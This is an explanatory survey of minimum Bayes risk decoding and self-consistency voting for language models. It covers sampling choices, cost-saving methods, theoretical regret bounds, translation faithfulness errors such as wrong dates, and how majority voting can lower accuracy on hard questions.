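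A poor candidate does little harm, because it scores low against the evidence and isn't chosen. But it wastes comparisons, and a list that contains only poor candidates can't produce a good output. Eikema and Aziz found that unadjusted samples covered the whole range of expected utility, while nucleus sampling and beam search mostly produced candidates near the top. For English-Nepali, where training data were scarce, beam search also produced a noticeable share of poor candidates.

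Bertsch and colleagues followed this advice when summarising news articles. They drew 30 evidence samples at a temperature of 1 and 30 candidates at 0.5. MBR decoding beat beam search with every utility they tried, including one designed for translation. An earlier study had found that MBR decoding with that utility did worse than beam search on the same articles with the same model. Bertsch and colleagues think this was probably because the earlier study reused its evidence samples as candidates.

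Vamvas and Sennrich (2024), in *Linear-time Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Reference Aggregation*, used the same 1,024 samples as both candidates and evidence. They drew them only from tokens with a probability of at least 0.02, so the evidence did not represent the model's full distribution. They acknowledge that this may bias the estimates but note that it has worked well in practice. One plausible reason is that the model's distribution is only a substitute for the human one. If a model gives too much probability to garbled text, removing improbable tokens could bring the evidence closer to what people would write.

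The utility can be any function that compares two texts, including the exact match between final answers used in self-consistency voting. MBR decoding usually improves scores most on the measure it uses as its utility, but it also inherits that measure's weaknesses, such as insensitivity to wrong names and numbers.

The direction of the comparison can matter too. If the utility is the share of a candidate's words that also appear in the evidence sample, a candidate consisting only of "The" would get a perfect score from almost every English sample. The reverse measure, the share of the evidence sample's words that appear in the candidate, would reward long, rambling outputs. *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) added the reverse comparison to the score with an adjustable weight. In 12 translation tests, increasing this weight made results worse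 when the utility was BLEU or chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters. A moderate weight generally helped with BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words.

The evidence distribution is normally one model's probabilities, but it can also be a mixture of outputs from several models. Bertsch and colleagues gave more weight to longer evidence samples to correct for length bias, which lowered the BLEU score for Romanian-English translation from 33.6 to 31.1, although beam search generally benefits from a similar correction. The uncorrected outputs were already almost exactly as long as the human references. They suggest that reweighting the samples made the estimates noisier, and that MBR decoding may not need the correction. That would make sense, because the empty or truncated outputs that make the mode a poor choice are rare among samples and so have little effect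 on an average.

### Making it cheaper

The number of comparisons becomes a problem when the utility is a neural network such as COMET, which is trained to predict human ratings of translations. The simplest way to reduce the number is to use fewer evidence samples than candidates. Eikema and Aziz got better translations from 1,005 candidates and 100 evidence samples than from 405 of each, while making about 40% fewer comparisons.

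They also proposed coarse-to-fine filtering, which scores all the candidates with a fast utility and then applies a slower one only to the top scorers. The fast utility only needs to keep the eventual winner among those top scorers. Theirs, simple word overlap, cut 405 candidates to 50.

*Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Confidence-based Pruning* (Cheng and Vlachos, 2023) describes an algorithm that drops weak candidates before it finishes scoring. With COMET, the algorithm first scores about 256 candidates against eight evidence samples, then repeatedly doubles the number of samples. At each stage, it redraws the evidence samples at random, with repetition, 500 times, and drops any candidate that matches or beats the current leader in no more than 1% of the redraws. The redraws reuse scores already computed, so they take almost no extra computation. On German-English, 85% of the final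 translations were the same as without pruning. For the rest, bilingual readers preferred the standard method's translation 48 times and the pruned method's 42 times, with 35 ties.

Vamvas and Sennrich's reference aggregation avoids pairwise comparison by averaging the evidence samples into a single artificial reference and comparing each candidate with that. For chrF, this means averaging the counts of character sequences, and for COMET, the lists of numbers that the network uses to represent each sentence. The method works only if the utility represents each text separately and those representations can be averaged. The score against an averaged reference also generally differs from the average of the individual scores, so the method needs testing with each trained utility. With COMET, it kept about 85% of the quality gain that pairwise comparison achieved over beam search.

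| Method | Comparisons per sentence with the main utility | With every candidate compared with every evidence sample |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer evidence samples | 100,500 | 1,010,025 |
| Coarse-to-fine filtering | 5,000 | 164,025 |
| Confidence-based pruning, with COMET | 3,831 | 65,082 |
| Reference aggregation | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

The total time falls by less, because the model still has to generate all the samples. In Eikema and Aziz's tests, filtering cut the scoring time from 23,156 seconds to 726, but generating candidates and evidence took another 8,066 seconds. Beam search took 194 seconds in total. Reference aggregation with COMET cut the total time per sentence from 27.9 seconds to 5.9, most of which was spent on sampling, while beam search took 0.2 seconds. Sampling time would probably matter even more for a language model that reasons at length before it answers.

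### What the guarantees of 2025 prove

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, worked out how far the output can fall short of the best possible one. They start from the human distribution, the probability that people would write each output, and define the best output as the one with the highest expected utility under it. The regret is the expected utility lost by returning the MBR output instead, on a scale from 0 to 1. With n samples, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

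regret ≤ 3√(ln(1/δ) / n) + (36 / n)√(d ln d) + 2W

Here d is the number of dimensions in the numerical representation of a text that the utility uses. W is the Wasserstein distance between the human distribution and the model's. It measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Moves between similar outputs count as short.

The first two terms come from using a limited number of samples, and they shrink towards zero as n grows. Once n is large, halving this part of the bound takes about four times as many samples. The number of possible outputs doesn't appear in the formula, which helps to explain how a small set of samples can be useful even when there are vastly more possible texts.

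In practice, though, the bound is weak. For a representation with 768 dimensions, a common size, and δ = 0.05, the first two terms sum to more than 1 until n reaches almost 2,900. Regret can't exceed 1, so with 30 or even 1,000 samples the bound rules nothing out. Ichihara and colleagues used four dimensions in their simulations, which makes the bound much smaller. They acknowledge that they haven't proved the bound is tight, so the actual regret may be far smaller.

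The proof also requires the utility to be an inner product, which multiplies the two texts' representations number by number and adds up the results. Some similarity measures have this form, but COMET doesn't. The analysis assumes that the same samples serve as candidates and evidence, although using separate samples often works better. If the utility only approximates the one people care about, the bound gains an error term that extra samples don't remove.

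Ichihara and colleagues derive a similar bound for returning the mode and find that the MBR bound is lower once there are enough samples. This fits the experiments but doesn't prove that MBR decoding is better, because both are only upper bounds and they measure different losses. Regret is a loss of utility for MBR decoding but a loss of probability for the mode.

### Why diversity among the samples matters

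Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, examine how the evidence samples work together. They compare the score that MBR decoding gives each candidate with the score that people would give it, and show that the average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

error = bias − diversity

Bias is the average squared gap between the human score and the score from a single evidence sample. Diversity is how much the scores from individual evidence samples vary around their own average. Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions, but not errors the samples share. Suppose people would score a candidate 0.6. If two evidence samples give it 0.4 and 0.8, bias and diversity are both 0.04, and the average has no error. If both samples give it 0.8, the bias is still 0.04 but the diversity is zero, so the average has a squared error of 0.04.

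Bias and diversity share a component and tend to rise together, so increasing diversity alone isn't a solution. Kamigaito and colleagues tested five ways of drawing evidence samples for translation, summarising and image captioning. They estimated bias from human-written references because human ratings would have been too expensive. Unadjusted sampling usually had the highest bias, but it sometimes gave the best outputs because its samples were also more diverse.

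They also prove that extra samples don't always help. If the samples are independent once the right choice is fixed, the information they provide about that choice never falls as more are added, but each new sample adds less. The experiments fit this pattern. On one captioning benchmark, the quality score rose from 42.9 with four evidence samples to 46.8 with 16 and 48.6 with 64.

The independence condition is doubtful for questions of fact, though Kamigaito and colleagues consider it natural because the model generates its samples separately. DeepSeek-V3, for example, miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK in every attempt. Someone who knew the right answer and saw one attempt fail would have good reason to expect the next to fail too, so the attempts weren't independent in the sense the theorem requires.

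### The best choice can still be false

The guarantee concerns what people would write, which may differ from what is true. Suppose 70% of people's answers about breaking a mirror predicted bad luck and 30% said that nothing would happen. Let the utility be 0.7 between different wordings of the same answer and 0 between the two answers. If there are many wordings of each, predicting bad luck has an expected utility of about 0.49, and saying that nothing would happen has about 0.21. A model that matched these people perfectly would have W = 0, and with enough samples its regret would also be zero. It would output the false prediction of bad luck, which is optimal by the theorem's standard.

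A more ambitious target would be what well-informed experts would write. W would then measure the distance between the experts and the model, so the model's misconceptions would increase it. But drawing more samples doesn't reduce W, and Ichihara and colleagues note that nobody can compute it in practice because it would require going through every possible sentence.

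## Did minimum Bayes risk decoding make translations more faithful?

Researchers have tested MBR decoding most thoroughly in machine translation, where people can check each output against the source sentence. A faithful translation keeps the meaning of the source without adding, dropping or changing anything. A translation with an invented date or a missing clause is wrong in much the same way as a wrong answer to a factual question, although a faithful translation of a false sentence is still false. The early experiments mostly measured similarity to a human translation, which is a looser standard.

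### Gains in some languages and losses in others

In 2020, Eikema and Aziz drew 30 samples for each source sentence and used METEOR both as the utility and to score the results.

| Average METEOR | Beam search | MBR decoding | Best of the 30 samples, picked with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out sentences, German | 23.1 | 22.7 | 26.0 |
| Held-out sentences, Sinhala and Nepali | 32.6 | 34.0 | 39.1 |
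| Test set, German | 37.1 | 34.4 | 38.3 |
| Test sets, Sinhala and Nepali | 24.3 | 26.0 | 28.9 |

On average, MBR decoding did better for Sinhala and Nepali, the two languages with little training data, and worse for German. On the test sets, it gained 3.6 points when translating into Nepali and 4.5 into Sinhala, but lost 0.6 points when translating from Nepali and 0.7 from Sinhala.

The comparison also favours MBR decoding in two ways. MBR decoding used METEOR as its utility, so it selected translations by the same metric used to judge the result. Eikema and Aziz also trained their models without label smoothing, a common technique that keeps a little probability on every token, because they wanted undistorted samples. Beam search with label-smoothed models scored 25.9 on the Sinhala and Nepali test sets, which cuts MBR decoding's advantage there from 1.7 points to 0.1.

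Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, used other language pairs and up to 100 samples. On text like the training data, MBR decoding scored closer to beam search as the number of samples grew, but did not overtake it. They could also raise the score on a given metric by choosing a utility closely related to it. Average scores therefore gave little reason to switch from beam search. The better argument for MBR decoding was that beam search fails in specific ways.

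### Why isolated errors disappear

One such failure is copying the source sentence instead of translating it. Müller and Sennrich added training pairs in which the "translation" was a copy of the source. When about 10% of the pairs were copies, beam search returned a copy for around 50% of sentences, and MBR decoding for fewer than 10%. With between 5% and 25% copies in the training data, MBR decoding scored much higher than beam search, by more than 10 BLEU points for Arabic-German. They acknowledge that the setting is artificial, because copies are easy to remove from real training data.

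A copy has the same advantage as the empty translation, in that its probability isn't split among many wordings. MBR decoding removes this advantage as long as copies are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 samples are identical copies and the other 90 are different translations. Let the utility be 1 between identical texts, 0.4 between two translations, and 0.05 between a translation and a copy. Then the scores are

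copy: (10 × 1 + 90 × 0.05) / 100 ≈ 0.15

translation: (1 + 89 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.05) / 100 ≈ 0.37

The copy loses easily because it resembles little of the pool. But with 30 copies, the copy scores about 0.34 and each translation about 0.30, so the copy wins even though 70% of the samples are real translations. This happens because the copies match one another perfectly, while good translations match only in part. A bad output can therefore win without being in the majority if it is common and always looks the same.

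Müller and Sennrich also looked at hallucinations, which in translation are fluent sentences unrelated to the source. These are common when a system translates a kind of text it wasn't trained on. They trained a German-English model on medical text and tested it on software texts, laws, subtitles and the Koran. MBR decoding produced fewer hallucinations than beam search or single samples, and it scored better overall in two of the four new domains. The mechanism is probably the same, since hallucinated translations rarely resemble one another.

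The hallucination test, however, counted only outputs that shared almost no character sequences with the reference (a chrF score below 0.01). It would not detect a wrong year or a missing "not".

*High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) suggests that selecting for agreement among samples helped. The team drew 1,000 German translations of each English sentence and selected one from this pool either by MBR decoding with BLEURT, a neural metric that, like COMET, predicts human ratings, or by quality estimation, which scores each candidate on its own against the source sentence. On a scale from 0 to 6, professional translators gave the MBR translations 4.67 and beam search 4.47, but the translations picked by two quality estimation metrics got only 4.05 and 3.44. Some of those had crucial errors or were unrelated to the source. Freitag and colleagues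 point out that MBR decoding penalises a sample that differs from the others, whereas quality estimation has no such safeguard.

### Biases inherited from the utility

Even after MBR decoding removes outlier outputs, the utility function can bias the length of the translations it selects. In Müller and Sennrich's German-French tests, human references averaged 20.2 tokens. MBR translations averaged 18.0 tokens when the utility gave more weight to how much of the candidate appeared in the other samples, and 20.9 when it gave more weight to how much of the other samples appeared in the candidate. With BLEU as the utility, they averaged 19.6, about the same as beam search. Müller and Sennrich tried to cancel the bias by combining both directions of comparison, but the translations were still too short, at about 19.4 tokens.

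MBR decoding also overuses common words and underuses rare ones, though less than beam search does. Random samples contain both at about the right rate, so the selection step must introduce the bias. When the utility counts matching words, a rare word adds little to a candidate's score because few other samples contain it. If 60 of 100 samples have "heart attack" and 20 have "myocardial infarction", a candidate with the medical term matches only 20 samples on that term. Both terms are correct here, but when the rare word is more precise than the common one, the same bias makes the translation less exact.

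### What professional translators found

Freitag and colleagues ran the first large test of MBR decoding with neural metrics and had nine professional translators judge the results. The translators marked each error as major (5 points) or minor (1 point, or 0.1 for minor punctuation errors). A score of 2 is therefore equivalent to two minor errors per sentence.

| | Error score, English-German | Error score, German-English | BLEU, English-German |
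|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.03 | 0.35 | 34.3 |
| MBR decoding with BLEU | 1.86 | 0.32 | 34.7 |
| MBR decoding with chrF | 2.14 | 0.38 | 34.2 |
| MBR decoding with BLEURT | 1.66 | 0.27 | 25.4 |
| Human translation | 0.39 | 0.45 | 31.5 |

BLEURT gave the best results in both directions, although the improvement over beam search was statistically significant only for English-German. The BLEU score fell by almost nine points at the same time. With BLEURT, MBR decoding chose less predictable wordings that shared fewer word sequences with the reference, and the translators liked them better. (The human German-English translation did badly because it contained critical errors.)

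Faithfulness improved too. For English-German, major mistranslations fell from 70 to 58 and major omissions from 18 to 7. Terms that didn't suit the context fell the most, from 151 to 98. For German-English, major mistranslations fell from 33 to 23. This is the best evidence that MBR decoding can make translations more faithful as well as more pleasant to read.

However, the result depended on a good translation model. When Freitag and colleagues repeated the English-German test with a model about a quarter of the size, MBR decoding lowered the translators' rating from 4.31 to 3.55 on the six-point scale. This seems to conflict with the results of Eikema and Aziz, who saw the largest gains where training data were scarce. But they measured quality only with METEOR, and automatic scores can mislead. MBR decoding raised the smaller model's BLEURT score from 69.7 to 70.5 even though it lowered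 the translators' rating.

### Wrong dates and misspelled names

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, looked for factual errors. They translated about 1,000 news sentences in each direction between German and English, using the same 100 samples as both candidates and evidence. They compared the numbers in each translation with those in the source and checked every mismatch by hand, so that "15:00" for "3 pm" didn't count as an error.

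In MBR translations, 4.4% of the numbers were wrong with BLEU as the utility and 4.6% with chrF++, a variant of chrF. With COMET, the share was 7.2% for a version trained on overall quality ratings and 16.6% for one trained on error annotations. COMET also led to more errors in people's names. Amrhein and Sennrich scored how well the names matched those in the reference, counting both missing and extra names. For English-German, MBR decoding scored 62.4 out of 100 with chrF++ and 54.2 with the better of the two COMET versions, compared with 70.0 for beam search and 77.7 for a second human translation.

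One German sentence said that a musician named Green left his band in 1970. With chrF++, MBR decoding returned "Already three years after the foundation, Green left the band in 1970." With COMET, it returned "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980." The COMET choice reads better but has the wrong decade. Amrhein and Sennrich noticed several such cases in which most of the samples contained the right number or name, but the selection step chose one that didn't.

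To find out why, they took correct translations, changed one detail at a time, and measured how far the average COMET score against the samples dropped. Changing an ordinary noun lowered the score by 0.232 on average, changing a name by 0.068, and changing a number by only 0.037. A single wrong digit in an English translation lowered it by 0.024. The scores of two human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average, so harmless differences in wording moved the score several times as much as a wrong digit did.

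The Green sentence shows what follows. The scores for wording below are invented, and the deduction for the wrong date is the measured 0.024.

| Candidate | Wording | Date | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1970 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980 | 0.500 | −0.024 | 0.476 |
| Already three years after the foundation, Green left the band in 1970 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |

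The top two candidates differ only in the date, and if both are in the pool, the one with the correct date wins. But samples of long sentences rarely include two that differ in only one detail. If the pool lacks the first candidate, the second beats the third because its better wording outweighs its wrong date.

If a utility ignored dates, and a sample's date was unrelated to the rest of its wording, the selected translation would have the wrong date about as often as a single random sample, however many samples were drawn. Picking the most common date would return 1970 whenever most samples contained it, but MBR decoding scores whole sentences, so the date is only one of the things that affect the score.

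Beam search got more numbers and names right than MBR decoding did with any utility in the study. This is probably because a year has few correct wordings, so after "left the band in" the correct year usually has most of the probability, and beam search tends to choose it. MBR decoding has to return one of its samples, with whatever year that sample contains. The weakness of the mode that motivated MBR decoding therefore doesn't apply to the parts of a sentence where only one wording is right.

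Noisy samples were only part of the problem. When Amrhein and Sennrich replaced the samples with two human references, COMET was still about five times as sensitive to ordinary nouns as to numbers. They also retrained COMET with about 61,000 extra examples that had corrupted numbers or names and lower scores. This helped, but MBR decoding still got fewer numbers right with the retrained COMET than with BLEU. They suspect that the language model inside COMET represents different numbers in very similar ways, which would be hard to undo with a little extra training.

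These experiments covered one language pair and versions of COMET from 2020 and 2021, so their error rates are weak evidence about current metrics. A utility trained to reproduce overall impressions of quality may still give too little weight to a small error that changes a fact.

### When the yardstick also picks the winner

Insensitivity to numbers is one case of a wider problem that Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) call metric bias in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. When a decoder picks the candidate with the highest of many imperfect scores, it often picks one that the metric overrates, so the score rises by more than the quality does. The same problem arose in the searches over reasoning steps by Dalal and colleagues.

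Researchers had tried to get around this by using one metric to choose translations and another to evaluate them. Kovacs and colleagues tested whether that works. They drew 128 samples per passage from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro in 14 language pairs. MBR decoding with MetricX, a neural metric, greatly improved the MetricX score, as expected. Compared with greedy decoding, it also raised the average scores on two other neural metrics, XCOMET-XXL (from 82.3 to 85.5) and CometKiwi23-XXL (from 76.8 to 79.0). But scores based on word overlap fell, with chrF dropping from 57.2 to 50.3.

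Human raters then marked errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs, with the same person judging every version of a passage. MBR decoding with a single neural metric generally did no better than greedy decoding. For Chinese-English, the translations chosen with MetricX were significantly worse, despite scoring higher on the other neural metrics. Scoring with a different neural metric had not removed the bias, perhaps because these metrics are trained on similar human ratings and so miss the same errors.

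MBR decoding hurt accuracy most. In Chinese user reviews, MBR decoding with MetricX cut the fluency error score from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the accuracy error score from 1.23 to 2.36. In one passage, a seller said that an item hadn't shipped yet and would go out in the afternoon. MBR decoding with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL chose a fluent but incorrect translation, in which the sellers "don't have it in stock yet".

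Kovacs and colleagues suggest that single-metric MBR decoding used to help mainly by improving fluency and style. Gemini's greedy translations were already fluent, and raters preferred them to the human references in all six language pairs, so there was less to gain, and the harm from metric bias outweighed the gain. That can't fully explain why the results differ from those of the earlier study by Freitag and colleagues, where mistranslations and omissions also fell. The choice of utility may also matter, because the 2024 human evaluation didn't include BLEURT. But Kovacs and colleagues doubt that BLEURT would have done better, since its scores agreed with the raters no more closely than those of the metrics they had tested.

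None of the metrics matched the raters' judgments very closely. When MetricX scored translations against the samples, its rank correlation with the raters was 0.29 for Chinese-English and only 0.09 for English-German (1 would be perfect agreement). The translations had already been through selection, which may distort these figures, and each passage had only one rater. Still, the low correlations make it less surprising that the top-scoring candidate out of 128 was often no better than the greedy translation.

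The most successful way of combining metrics was to have each one rank all 128 candidates, then return the candidate with the best average rank. The resulting translations had significantly fewer errors overall than greedy translations, and the combination was the best system for every language pair except English-Hindi. In the example of the seller, two other metrics scored the "in stock" translation lower than the greedy one, and the combination chose a translation without that mistake. Combining metrics works as long as their errors differ. The gains were uneven. For Chinese-English, the combination cut the score for accuracy errors from 1.38 to 0.96 in manuals but raised it slightly in user reviews, from 1.23 to 1.35.

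Including word-overlap measures in the combination may have helped keep facts correct, since Amrhein and Sennrich found that a changed number affects BLEU and chrF++ scores more than a changed noun does. Nobody has yet tested whether such a combination fixes the errors in dates and names.

### MBR decoding in the competitions of 2025 and 2026

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition that shows what system builders use. In 2025, 11 of the 36 teams reported using MBR decoding (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Most combined it with other steps. For example, *SYSTRAN @ WMT 2025 General Translation Task* (Zhang, Khater and colleagues, 2025) describes an English-Japanese system that applied MBR decoding and paragraph-level reranking to a fine-tuned model with nine billion parameters.

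In the human evaluation, these teams' best placings ranged from first, for the Algharb system in English-Chinese, to somewhere between 12th and 17th. The teams also differed in their models, training data and editing steps, so the ranking can't isolate the effect of MBR decoding. The best system overall, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came out ahead in 14 language pairs without MBR decoding. The organisers gave it only an instruction to translate and set the temperature to zero.

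*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its automatic scores might favour systems that use MBR decoding or quality estimation, and that the human evaluation would replace them. A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair but did considerably worse with human judges. Its team didn't report using MBR decoding, so a gap between metric scores and human judgement can evidently have other causes, possibly including training a model on the metrics themselves. Kocmi and colleagues note that some teams had used one of the competition's own scoring methods as a training reward.

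*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for all 23 translation directions that also chooses from a pool of candidates, but by votes rather than similarity. Language models compare every pair of candidates, and the candidate with the most votes wins. On the 2025 test data, this did clearly better than scoring each candidate separately. The candidates aren't independent draws, because the system samples them sequentially with a prompt that asks for refinements. Their agreement with one another would therefore be weak evidence of the model's probabilities, and the votes measure the judges' preferences.

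## How does self-consistency voting work, and when does it lower accuracy?

In translation, the utility functions that compare candidates can fail to penalize a wrong digit or name. Self-consistency avoids this by comparing only the final answers and requiring an exact match, so 1970 and 1980 count as different. This limits the method to questions with short answers that a program can compare, such as sums, dates and multiple-choice options. For those questions, basic probability is enough to work out what happens as the number of samples grows.

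### Sampling, extracting and counting

The method that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022 has three steps:

1. Show the model a few worked examples that reason step by step before giving an answer, followed by the question.
2. Sample several outputs, each with its own line of reasoning and a final answer.
3. Extract the final answers, ignore the reasoning, and return the most frequent answer.

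Self-consistency voting needs no extra training and no second model. Wang and colleagues drew 40 samples per question and compared the vote with a single greedy output from the same prompt. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. The strongest GPT-3 model they tested gained just as much, from 60.1% to 78.0%, but the much weaker UL2-20B rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

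### A search for the most probable answer

When Bertsch and colleagues treat voting as MBR decoding, the utility is 1 if two outputs have the same final answer and 0 if they don't. The expected utility of an output h with final answer a is then

U(h) = Σ p(y | x), summed over all outputs y whose final answer is a

This sum is the probability of a in the answer distribution, so maximising it returns the model's most probable answer. Self-consistency is therefore a search for the mode of the answer distribution rather than the mode of the distribution over whole texts.

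The most probable final answer can be adequate even when the most probable full output isn't, because counting answers combines the probability of all the wordings that reach the same answer. The blank translation was the most probable output only because the probability of good translations was split between many wordings. If a model solves a problem correctly 40% of the time, the right answer has a probability of 0.4, however many ways there are to explain it. A blank output with a probability of one in a thousand is far less likely, and it contains no final answer to count.

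Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability of its whole text. On GSM8K, this cut PaLM's accuracy from 74.4% to 59.9%, not much better than greedy decoding. This is probably because weighting counts probability twice, since more probable texts already appear more often among the samples. An answer's total then estimates the sum of p(y | x)² over the texts that lead to it. Like choosing the single most probable text, this can favor an answer with one probable text over a more probable answer spread across many texts. Suppose 40 texts with a probability of 0.01 each lead to the right answer, and one text with a probability of 0.1 leads to a wrong one. The right answer is four times as probable, but its sum of squares is 0.004, against 0.01 for the wrong one.

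Weighting each sample's vote by its average probability per token gave an accuracy of 74.1%. These averages were so similar across samples that the weights hardly changed the outcome.

Voting also worked better with random samples than with beam search outputs, which gave biased estimates in MBR decoding for translation too.

### What the vote converges on

As the number of samples grows, the share of votes for each answer approaches that answer's probability. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) state this formally for the most frequent answer in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*. As a result, the accuracy of the vote on a single question tends to 1 if the model's most probable answer is right and to 0 if it is wrong, as Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts*. They also prove that accuracy over a whole benchmark tends to the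 share of questions whose most probable answer is right, a limit they call the modal ceiling.

The argument assumes that the samples are independent once the question is fixed. This holds under ordinary sampling, because every run starts from the same prompt with fresh random draws. Bay and Yearick tested this by repeatedly running a small Llama model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems. The model's success rate on each problem hardly changed between runs, and they attributed a correlation of only 0.0007 to dependence between samples.

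Pooled over all the problems, however, the correlation was 0.40. One right answer suggests that the problem is easy, which makes another right answer more likely. So a model's errors can be correlated across a benchmark even when its samples are drawn independently. Drawing more samples doesn't remove a model's bias toward a wrong answer.

The vote settles faster when the gap between the two most probable answers is larger. If their probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2, the difference in votes reaches twice its standard error at about 56 samples. If they are 0.31 and 0.29, it takes about 6,000. In practice, most of the benefit tends to come early. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Mirror-Consistency*, report that GPT-3.5-turbo scored 75.9% on GSM8K with one output, 85.2% with 10 votes and 85.4% with 20. Their own method, which asks the model to reflect on disagreements between its answers and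 adds the resulting advice to the next prompt, scored 86.7% with 10 answers and 19 calls to the model. The convergence argument doesn't apply to this method, because the answers are not independent and their distribution changes with each new piece of advice.

The right answer often wins the vote without a majority. In the MATH-500 data, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was right in more than half of its 256 samples on only 20% of the problems, yet voting picked the right answer on 45%. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. The right answer appeared at least once on 88% of the problems, so on 43% of all problems it appeared but lost the vote.

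### Three questions with identical votes

Suppose a model answers three multiple-choice questions with four options each. On every question, it gives one option a probability of 0.4 and the other three 0.2 each. On question 1, the favourite is right. On questions 2 and 3, the right answer is one of the options with 0.2. If ties are broken at random, the chance that the vote is right changes as follows:

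| Samples | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.99 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

Voting raises mean accuracy from 0.27 to 0.33 but lowers accuracy on two of the three questions. If p is the accuracy of a single sample on a question, voting with enough samples raises accuracy by 1 − p when the model's most probable answer is right and lowers it by p when that answer is wrong. In the second case, p must be below one half because a wrong answer is more probable than the right one. Mean accuracy can therefore rise even when voting hurts most questions, if the gains on the others are large enough.

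The three questions also look the same from the votes alone. In each, the most common answer has a vote share near 0.4, and nothing in the samples shows that this answer is correct for only one of them.

### Harm on most questions, with a higher average

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured this effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The study drew 64 samples per question at a temperature of 0.7 from two small models without special training in reasoning. Bahuguna developed the hypotheses on 47 questions and registered them, with numerical thresholds, before testing them on the other 151. All of them passed, including the prediction that voting would lower accuracy on at least a third of the questions. These are the results for the full set:

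| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy of one sample | 0.342 | 0.273 |
| Mean accuracy of a 64-sample vote | 0.369 | 0.313 |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |

The high harm rates mostly follow from how often the vote is wrong. When the vote includes nearly all the samples, its accuracy on each question is either 0% or 100%. Qwen's vote was wrong on about 63.1% of the questions, and voting lowered accuracy on all of these except the ones where no sample was right, since accuracy there was already zero. The harm rate is therefore the vote's error rate minus the share of questions with no right samples. The published figures imply that this share was about 6.5% for Qwen and 3.0% for Llama.

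With only four options, nearly all questions get at least one right answer in 64 samples, so any model whose vote is usually wrong will show harm on most questions. The headline result therefore mostly means that these two models' most common answers were usually wrong. Llama's single-sample accuracy was also barely above the 25% expected from random guessing, so Qwen is the more informative case.

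The size of the losses is more informative. Bahuguna calculated how accurate Qwen would be if someone who knew the right answers chose the better of one sample and the full vote on each question. The result was 0.462, which is 12.0 points above a single sample and 9.3 points above voting. Averaged over all questions, voting therefore gained 12.0 points from the questions it helped and lost 9.3 from those it harmed, for a net gain of 2.7 points. The average loss on a harmed question was about 16 points. For Llama, the gains were 13.7 points and the losses were 9.7.

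Whether these losses matter depends on which questions a person asks. Voting slightly raises the chance of a right answer to a random question from this set, but for someone who asks mostly the harder kind, it may lower that chance from one in five to almost zero.

*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) sorts questions by single-sample accuracy and finds a similar pattern. Voting helped on the easy questions and either made no difference or lowered accuracy on the hard ones. This too is nearly inevitable, because if most samples are right, the most common answer must be right, and if very few are, it is probably wrong.

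### When more samples lower the average

Mean accuracy can also fall as the number of votes grows. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) show in *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* that a mixture of easy and hard questions can make accuracy rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. This happens because votes on different questions converge at different speeds.

For example, suppose a single call has an accuracy of 0.8 on the easy 60% of a set of yes-or-no decisions and 0.45, slightly worse than a coin toss, on the remaining 40%.

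| Votes | Easy decisions | Hard decisions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| 11 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| 101 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |

Almost all of the improvement on easy decisions comes within the first 11 votes. Beyond that, adding votes keeps lowering accuracy on hard decisions, until overall accuracy is lower than that of a single call.

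In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B judged whether the work of AI coding agents met individual requirements. For 80.2% of the requirements, the model's judgement was right more often than not, and a vote of seven was right 99.6% of the time. For the other 19.8%, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 2.4% with seven and 0% with nine. The 0% was inevitable because the study used the same nine judgements to sort the requirements. But the steady decline before that matches the theory and explains why the model's overall accuracy didn't simply rise with the number of votes.

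A mix of easy and hard questions isn't enough to lower accuracy, though. Bahuguna found that difficulty varied a great deal within GPQA Diamond, yet Qwen's mean accuracy on the 151 test questions stayed within about half a point as the number of samples grew.

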